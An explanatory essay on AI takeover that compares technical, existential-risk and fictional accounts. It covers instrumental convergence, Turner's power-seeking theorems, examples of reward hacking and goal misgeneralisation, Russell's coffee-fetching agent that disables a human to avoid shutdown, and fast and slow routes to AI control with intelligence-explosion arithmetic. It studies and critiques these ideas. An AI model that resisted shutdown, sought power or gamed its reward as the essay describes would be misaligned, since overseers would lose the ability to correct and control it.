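# How AI might take over the world: technical, existential-risk and fictional accounts and what each assumes

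## What does "AI takeover" mean, and what are the three views of it?

An AI takeover is the gaining of decisive power over human affairs by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, suddenly or gradually, against human wishes. The idea is older than the electronic computer. It appeared in a newspaper satire in 1863, and playwrights, computer scientists and philosophers have since developed it in different ways. No takeover has happened, so the literature consists of arguments, estimates and stories, along with a growing number of experiments on current AI systems.

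"Power" here means anything that helps many different agents pursue many different aims, such as money, general-purpose technology and political office. The philosopher Adam Bales uses the word this way in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a good basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach does this with their consent and for their benefit, so nobody would say that the coach has disempowered the team. This is why the definition includes the words "against human wishes". An AI system that runs an electricity grid under engineers who can overrule it has a good deal of power but has not taken over. Power becomes decisive when people could no longer reverse the arrangement if they tried.

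Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems exercise illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build a decent life for themselves, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement, which is what most writers on takeover have in mind, means that humanity as a whole loses its say in where civilisation goes. These losses need not occur together. People might live comfortably for centuries, for example, with no influence over anything larger than their own households. Bales also cautions, as the debate often fails to, that AI systems gaining power does not necessarily mean that humans lose it. The most radical losses would require extremely strong AI systems, and he finds the case for such systems still speculative.

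Writers disagree about whether "takeover" should cover slow change. Bales uses the word only for AI systems actively seizing power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses it for any process by which AI comes to make the key decisions, either because people delegate them to AI, which is cheaper and more productive, or because AI systems win a conflict over energy and raw materials. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a similar distinction between a decisive path, where one overwhelming event causes the damage, and an accumulative path, where smaller harms build up until society can no longer recover.

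Under the wider usage, a takeover can happen even if people hand over each decision willingly, so "against their wishes" has to apply to the outcome. A company may want software to do its purchasing, and its rivals may want the same, without anyone wanting a world in which no person can take those decisions back.

### Extinction, human coups and lost jobs

A takeover need not kill anyone, and humanity could die out without one, from an asteroid or an engineered virus. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) both among the sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life and among the futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been worth having. Bales points out that extinction would also end human influence, and that losing influence would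 remove one safeguard against extinction, namely that those who make the big decisions mostly want humanity to continue.

A human group that seizes power with AI's help poses a different danger. People outside the group might be just as powerless as after a machine takeover, but humans would still be in charge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore classes this danger as misuse, separate from power-seeking by AI systems, and *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, an outline by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also lists it separately. The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly will not take over on its own account, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs. If a junta took power using AI systems and then lost control of them, the coup would have turned into an AI takeover.

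AI takeover is most often confused with job loss, which is also the hardest case to separate from it. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reported in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms. This is serious for those workers, but it doesn't transfer decisions about the future of society from people to machines. Automation begins to look like takeover when AI systems make the decisions and nobody can stop using them without falling behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might happen. AI systems start with emails and administrative chores, then supervise departments and supply chains, until business moves too fast for human managers to follow and companies need more AI just to keep up. An army that gave up its AI would lose to one that had kept it. Power would then have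 passed to AI systems without their seizing it, a process that other writers call gradual disempowerment.

### The systems in question

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook in defining an AI agent as something that receives percepts from its environment and performs actions. This definition is general enough to include chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners. The agents at the centre of the current debate are mostly language models with access to tools.

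A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a vast collection of text, compare its prediction at each point with the word that actually follows, and adjust its billions of internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. After enough of these corrections, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, as well as the characters and plots that people have written, including those about rebellious machines. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by training it on examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, and setting it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass certain tests.

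Developers turn the model into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model produces the next command. This continues until the job is finished or someone stops it.

Developers can describe the behaviour they want and train a system towards it, but they do not write its aims in code, so they then have to find out whether the training worked. If the system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, it is usually called misaligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) shows that misalignment has several meanings in the research literature. A chatbot that gives rude answers is misaligned in one sense, but the sense that matters for takeover is narrower and concerns a system that works to bring about undesirable effects in the real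 world.

### Three accounts

Technical arguments address how a takeover could happen, including why an AI system would seek power, what abilities it would need, and what steps could lead to its success. AI Impacts outlines the usual argument, in which people build AI systems that have goals and make better strategic decisions than humans. This advantage lets the systems take control, and because their goals differ from those of humans, they bring about a future that humans would reject.

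The existential-risk framing concerns what humanity would lose in an AI takeover and how likely that loss is. Writers who use it ask whether machines would rule, and also whether their rule would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Fiction presents AI takeover as a story with characters, motives and an ending. In the usual plot, which may be called the conflict model, a hostile machine with human-like motives fights people, and either side could win. An author can choose this plot because it is exciting, or to comment on slavery or factory work, whether or not they think it likely.

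The three views are compatible, and one author may use all of them, as Bostrom's 2002 paper does. It describes a mechanism in which programmers mistakenly make a minor goal the machine's supreme one. For example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The paper also sorts disasters by what they would destroy and ranks them roughly by probability. It draws on fiction too, using Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the model of a stable world government that halts progress.

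Someone can accept one account without accepting the others. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of the technical argument, but he still thinks it is worth working out what would follow if they did. Someone else might accept every technical step but deny that the resulting world would be a catastrophe.

### How the accounts separated

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, applied the theory of evolution to machines in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, was signed "Cellarius". Butler suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He argued that people would therefore keep improving machines, and would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to people. In a deadpan tone, he judged that humans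 would probably be better off as well-kept domestic animals. He then demanded "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun.

Butler's letter combines a mechanism for takeover, a judgment about what would be lost and a good story in a few pages, and nothing in it suggests that he thought of them as separate subjects. Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler reused the material for the "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

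The best-known early story of machine revolt is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote in 1920 and that opened in Prague early in 1921. It introduced the word "robot" and a plot in which artificial workers rise against their makers. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, sees its pattern of the slave ready to revolt in later figures such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. But Čapek's robots were made of flesh, and Jordan reads the play as a critique of mechanisation and what it does to people. When George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, Čapek replied that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots".

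Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, returned the idea from fiction to non-fiction. In Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he predicted that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His brief argument was that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He referred listeners to Butler's *Erewhon* for a picture of the takeover.

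The statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its classic form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how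 to keep it under control.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He expected it to be a large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point about control outside science fiction. But his argument depends largely on the proviso that the machine be docile, and he did not say how anyone would ensure that. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge complained in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

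Bostrom's 2002 paper gave takeover a place in a general theory of existential risk, beside nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Fiction now figured partly as a source of error. Bostrom argued that people who judge plausibility by films and novels will overrate whatever makes a good story, which he called the "good-story bias". He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind simply goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. The Singularity Institute, an early research organisation on AI risk, later separated the subject from fiction more sharply. It said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and left the resentful robot to science fiction. The danger it saw was indifference, because human survival takes scarce resources and AI systems might have other uses for them.

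### Assumptions and tests

An assumption here is a claim that an account fails without. The philosopher Leonard Dung's assumptions are unusually easy to find in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He claims that it will be possible by 2100 to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that if it is possible, somebody will build it, because of incentives and the difficulty of coordinating restraint. He also claims that some of this AI is likely to be misaligned, since alignment looks like a hard technical problem, and that misaligned AI of that strength will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. His conclusion depends on all four claims. Bostrom's solar-system calculator, by contrast, is only an illustration, and the argument would stand even if somebody showed that no machine would ever do that particular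 thing.

A test is an observation that would come out differently if the claim were false. Suppose researchers give an agent a task that would go better if it took computer access that nobody had granted. If increasingly capable agents never take the access over many varied trials, that is some evidence against Dung's last premise, and if they often take it, that supports the premise. The design of the trial matters a great deal. If the instructions tell the agent to reach its goal at any cost, a system that only follows instructions would take the access too, so the result is little evidence of whether AI systems seek power without being told to.

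Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, hold that the futures in them can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They are right about the whole chain of events leading to a takeover, at least until one happens. But researchers can already test some individual links in the chain by setting up the relevant conditions and observing how AI systems behave. The harder problem is that Dung's premises are about systems much stronger than those available for study, so even a clear result must be extrapolated to a case nobody has observed.

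Bareis and colleagues also found that a considerable share of the papers define uncontrollable AI by inner states such as consciousness or sentience, for which no agreed test exists. The technical argument does not need AI to have such states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes power-seeking as an effective strategy for reaching goals, which does not require an AI to want things as humans do.

Other assumptions cannot be tested by experiment. For example, the claim that losing humanity's long-term future would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive is a value judgement, which no observation of AI systems could refute. A play or film does not depend on the truth of its premises. *R.U.R.* would be no worse a play if robots turned out to be impossible, and its premises need to be true only for a reader who takes the story as a forecast.

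## Why would an AI system seek power?

Dung's argument depends on a strong misaligned AI system trying to disempower humanity, and it is not obvious why one would. The usual explanation is that developers build systems to pursue goals, but training does not reliably give those systems the goals the developers intended. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can do little towards any goal once it is switched off. A capable system therefore has a reason to gain power and resist shutdown, even if nobody designed it to care about either.

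In this argument, a system pursues a goal if it chooses its actions to bring about a result and changes them when something gets in the way. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense.

Intelligent software need not have goals. The philosopher Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a superintelligent system could not be like most technology and play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that developers have good reason to turn language models into agents, because a system that carries out complex plans unaided can replace human labour. The claim that AI systems will have goals is therefore mostly a prediction about what companies will choose to build.

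### How training can miss its target

In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical score, called a reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is only a stand-in for what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent earned reward for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This is a case of misspecified reward, in which the score encourages behaviour the developers don't want.

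An AI system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score correctly measures what its designers want. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped it open more chests, and the agent learned to collect keys for their own sake. In new environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. It is hard to catch in advance because the intended goal and the mistaken one can produce the same behaviour, and the same scores, throughout training.

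In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a highly intelligent system need not give up a pointless goal such as collecting keys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a system could use all of these to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being, but argues that a system could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

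The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher points out that Bostrom defends the thesis by supposing that a superintelligent system *could* have final goals that are stable and override everything else. This does not make such goals likely. Gallow notes that if developers train a system for a task, a desire to do that task seems more probable than any other particular desire. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, but any reason to expect bad values has to come from failures of training, such as the bucket and keys examples.

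### Different goals, the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. He predicted that advanced systems would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. He observed that most people fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

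Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would raise their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

His example is a system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would let it calculate more decimals. If people might switch it off or change its goal, it has a reason to stop them, because either would mean fewer decimals. A modest goal may not avoid the problem. A system that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking the count, and acquire more equipment to do so, as long as checking had no downside and there was nothing else it preferred to do.

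Bostrom qualifies the thesis more than popular versions do. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, and an agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence. Resources may take more effort to acquire than they are worth, or competitors may already hold them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he nevertheless concluded that one could begin to see the outlines of an argument that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe. As Gallow observes, Bostrom never set out that argument explicitly, and he marked most of his claims as speculative.

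### Is the wish for power an evolved instinct?

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), accused writers on AI disasters of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that humans associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped their primate ancestors win status and mates. AI systems, they wrote, have no survival instinct because they have not gone through natural selection. Even among animals the association is loose. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates.

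Pinker's objection works well against a machine that wants to rule for the sake of ruling, as in much fiction. It is weaker against Omohundro and Bostrom, who agree that intelligence does not supply goals. Pinker himself comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis. Omohundro and Bostrom treat power only as a means to an agent's goals, so the agent needs no instinct for power to seek it.

In a 2019 online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with a toy problem in which an agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off on the way, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. If the chance of interference is 1 percent, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99 percent to 100 percent, so the agent's best plan includes pressing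 it. Russell stressed that the agent has no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct.

Russell's arithmetic is correct, but the agent in his example has no other reward at stake. If the designers also penalized it for disabling a person, and the penalty were worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee, the agent would leave the button alone. Zador and LeCun expect designers to get such penalties right, since they write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". Their disagreement with Russell is therefore less about instincts than about how reliably people can set goals, and the example of the agent with the bucket on its head slightly supports Russell.

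Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes a different reply from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that AI systems do undergo natural selection, because companies and armies compete to develop them, and that this selection will make them selfish. But buyers mostly select for usefulness, as Samuel Butler noticed in 1863, and breeding dogs for usefulness did not produce an animal that tries to rule people. Hendrycks's argument must also assume that competition will reward AI systems for serving their own interests against those of their owners.

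### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" with something precise enough to prove theorems about.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know how much the agent values each outcome, so assume the four values are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so staying on is the best choice three times in four. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, it would be the best choice 99 times in 100. Staying on is more likely to be best because it makes more outcomes available, even though the agent places no value on being switched on in itself.

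The theorems do not require independent values. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. In 18 of them the highest number belongs to an outcome that requires staying on, and in 6 it belongs to shutdown. Turner and colleagues similarly take any reward function (a rule that gives each state of the environment a reward), swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. They prove that, under certain symmetries in the environment, at least as many of these functions favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

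They define the power of a position as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, taken over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's position and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. V\* is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being at s, and E is the average over possible goals. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the four values in the small example are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

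The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. When a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single state that the player can never leave, while a living player can reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions over the game's states, including many unrelated to its real score, a player that maximises its long-run average reward avoids dying immediately.

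The theorems concern optimal policies. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other rule would earn more reward. Trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and the general result about shutdown assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

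A more troublesome assumption behind Turner and colleagues' result is that every way of reassigning rewards among states counts equally. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some assignments far more likely than others. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering anyone else.

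### What the theorems do not show about trained systems

Thorstad has taken the point about the spread of goals furthest. Suppose a man can either help an old woman across the road or rob her, and he values helping highly and robbery very little. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he nearly became one. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, most of the possible swaps would favour some crime, but he would be no more dangerous than before. Counting the swaps does not show how he came by his values, or how a trained AI system came by its own.

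Thorstad also challenges the argument by changing the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and that developers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this reply abandons counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

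This seems right as a criticism of the theorems as forecasts. They describe what to expect from an optimal agent when we know nothing about its goals, but developers know something about the goals of the systems they build. A defender of the wider argument can still say that it never depended on goals being random. The key-collecting agent's goal was close to the intended one, and a goal can be close to the intended one and still omit something important.

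The fact that power is useful to an agent does not show that the agent will seek it, still less that it will go as far as disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent would disempower humanity only if its other concerns counted for very little. Misalignment can also be too slight to be dangerous, as in a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea.

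Thorstad doubts that systems built on language models will have such extreme gaps in their values. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it as unnecessary harm. He argues that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to fixate on keys, and that the published examples of misgeneralised goals mostly involve very simple agents.

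He is right that instructions to a language model convey far more of their intended meaning than a score for visible tomatoes does. But the chatbot's answer is weak evidence for the rest of his argument, because developers reward models for giving such answers, and a model that can explain why a plan is wrong may still follow a similar one in the middle of a long task. A system can know what people value without acting on it, as Bostrom argues. Only observing what systems do can show how far their actions depart from what they know, and researchers have begun to make such observations.

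### How much follows from random goals?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, which Thorstad disputes, and asks what the agent would choose. He assigns each way the world could be a random degree of desirability, independent of the others, and supposes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to satisfy its desires best.

Gallow finds that between any two options, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, keep its present desires intact, or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or collecting resources. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by developing advanced technology first. The biases he does find can be small. In one illustration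 with three options, the agent's chances of choosing each one range from 29 to 38 percent. The biases can also conflict, because an act that opens up many later choices usually makes the future less predictable. Gallow wrote in reply to a critic that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a given decision.

Gallow's even odds between pairs of options are compatible with Turner's result, as the example with four outcomes shows. Shutdown is as likely as not to be better than any single one of the three outcomes that require staying on, but the odds are three to one that one of those three is the best of all four. The comparison with the whole group is the relevant one for predicting whether an agent will let people switch it off, and Gallow's bias towards later choices captures part of it.

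His assumption of independence is harder to defend, since an agent would probably place similar values on similar outcomes. Correcting it does not necessarily strengthen the case for fearing power-seeking. If the three outcomes were nearly identical, they would count as little more than one, and the chance that staying on is best would fall from three in four towards one in two. Dreamland also depends on an agent valuing similar outcomes similarly.

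Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, and he partly vindicates the original idea. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is larger in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can always do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it.

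Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this, and a case with four outcomes shows how. One option, a veto, lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other option, a boost, lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost, so it takes the veto. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost, so it takes the boost. Nobody can predict which option an agent will prefer without some knowledge of its goals.

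The uncertainty shrinks as the available power approaches the ability to bring about any outcome. Near-absolute power makes almost every goal easier to reach, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents of this kind, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power, he thinks convergence may be of little help in predicting how AI systems will behave. The strength of the motive therefore depends partly on the system's abilities and on who could oppose it.

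Even near-absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so the argument still depends on a conflict between what the system pursues and what people want.

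### Do language models have goals to protect?

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents with definite final goals, and a language model may not have any. The same model can argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next, or write as a virtuous character and then as a dishonest one. It is not clear what such a system would be protecting if it resisted shutdown.

The argument applies even to a goal that lasts only as long as a task. Until an agent built on a language model finishes the job a user gave it, an interruption is an obstacle, as in Russell's coffee example. A short task, however, gives the agent only a small reason to seek power. An agent booking a flight might gain from a password that nobody gave it, but it would gain nothing from controlling the airline. An agent would seek much more power only if its tasks were far longer and broader, or if training had built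 tendencies into the model that persisted whatever the user asked for.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not neglecting the means to any goal it still has. If they are right, goal preservation does not belong on Bostrom's list, but an agent still has reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown for as long as it has the goal.

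### What the argument still needs

To seek power, an AI system must act to achieve results and persist when it meets obstacles. It does not need a single permanent goal, although the mathematical results on power-seeking assume agents far more consistent than any real one.

The system must also learn people's goals imperfectly, giving so little weight to human control that gaining power seems worth the harm to people. A minor difference in goals would not be enough. Thorstad's criticism is strongest here, because the theorems don't show how often training produces such a system.

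Finally, the system must look far enough ahead. Suppose that in the small example, staying on leads first to a waiting room, with the three outcomes beyond it. An agent that considers only its next step compares shutdown with the waiting room, and under random values each is equally likely to be better. The odds that it prefers staying on return to three in four only if it gives enough weight to the outcomes beyond the room. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation has the same limit, since it applies to goals that extend some way into the future.

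The argument does not require an AI system to be malicious or conscious. The coffee-fetching agent is neither, and its best plan for getting the coffee still includes pressing the button.

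## By what routes could an AI system gain control?

An AI system would begin as software on other people's computers. To take control, it would need more than a motive for gaining power. It would have to reach a position in which people could not overrule it. Writers on takeover describe a fast route and a slow route to that position. On the fast route, one system becomes far more capable than everyone else within days or months and uses its lead to take control. On the slow route, people hand work and decisions to many AI systems over years, until they can no longer take them back.

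Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that discussions of AI catastrophe seldom give concrete steps from present systems to disaster. Accounts of the fast route, for example, present equations and data for the first step, self-improvement, but many do not describe how the AI would then take control.

### One system pulls ahead

The fast route starts from Good's intelligence explosion and is best known from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It ends with one system holding a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. This story is nicknamed "brain in a box" because the system starts with little besides its intelligence, in a world much like today's.

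Self-improvement could turn an ordinary lead into a very large one. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If its research speeds up tenfold, it makes five years of progress, at the old pace, in the six months the rival needs to reach the point where the speed-up began. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives this widening gap as one reason to expect a winner-take-all contest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that the checks between states and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest.

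Nobody knows how large a lead an actor would need to take control. An actor that tries to rule the world will meet opposition from everyone, which suggests that it needs a sizeable share of the world's money, weapons or computing power. But a few human conquerors began with almost nothing and came to rule a large part of humanity by winning followers. An AI system with few resources would also need people, or other AI systems, to act for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly separates intelligence from resources, authority and coordination. A superhuman test score shows that a system can solve the problems in the test, but it is weak evidence of what the system can get done in the world.

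### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Let R be the research output of AI systems, and suppose that R grows at a rate that depends on its own size:

dR/dt = R^r

The unit of time is chosen so that no other constant is needed. The exponent r measures how strongly better AI feeds back into AI research. The time R takes to double is the integral of 1/R^r from R to 2R, which for any r other than 1 comes to

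R^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1) / (1 − r)

R starts the next doubling twice as large, so the time it takes is multiplied by 2^(1−r). If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and growth is explosive. If r is 0.7, each takes about 1.23 times as long, and growth slows.

Small differences in r greatly change how long growth takes. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, take ten years when r is 1, a little under six years when r is 1.2, and about thirty years when r is 0.7. When r is 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years, at which point the equation makes R infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He takes the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must become dominant before then.

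The exponent comes from a standard model in the economics of innovation, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered:

dR/dt = δ × L^λ × R^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With only human researchers, L grows slowly. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L grows in proportion to R, because more efficient software amounts to more researchers. The exponents of R then combine to give 1 + λ − β, which is the r of the simple equation. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β.

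The new workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about half a million to do a day of a human researcher's work. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

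### What is the value of r?

Most published estimates are of the ratio λ/β, which economists also call r. This ratio passes 1 at the same point as Ord's exponent and equals it when β is 1. For other values of β, the two give different doubling times.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated the ratio for three fields of AI research, with central values between about 1.2 and 1.9 and the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate what these figures would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. Each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the doubling time started at four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

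The evidence for those values is thin. For two of the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's range of uncertainty includes values below 1, and they stress that no one can measure the inputs and outputs of AI research well. For example, they counted researchers by counting the names on published papers. The data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. A study of computer chess by Erdil and co-authors put the ratio at 0.83. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) considers the same line of research and calls explosive growth in software plausible and the evidence inconclusive, which still seems right.

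### Bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that a process with many necessary parts can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work of AI research instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would be only ten times faster, however capable the systems became.

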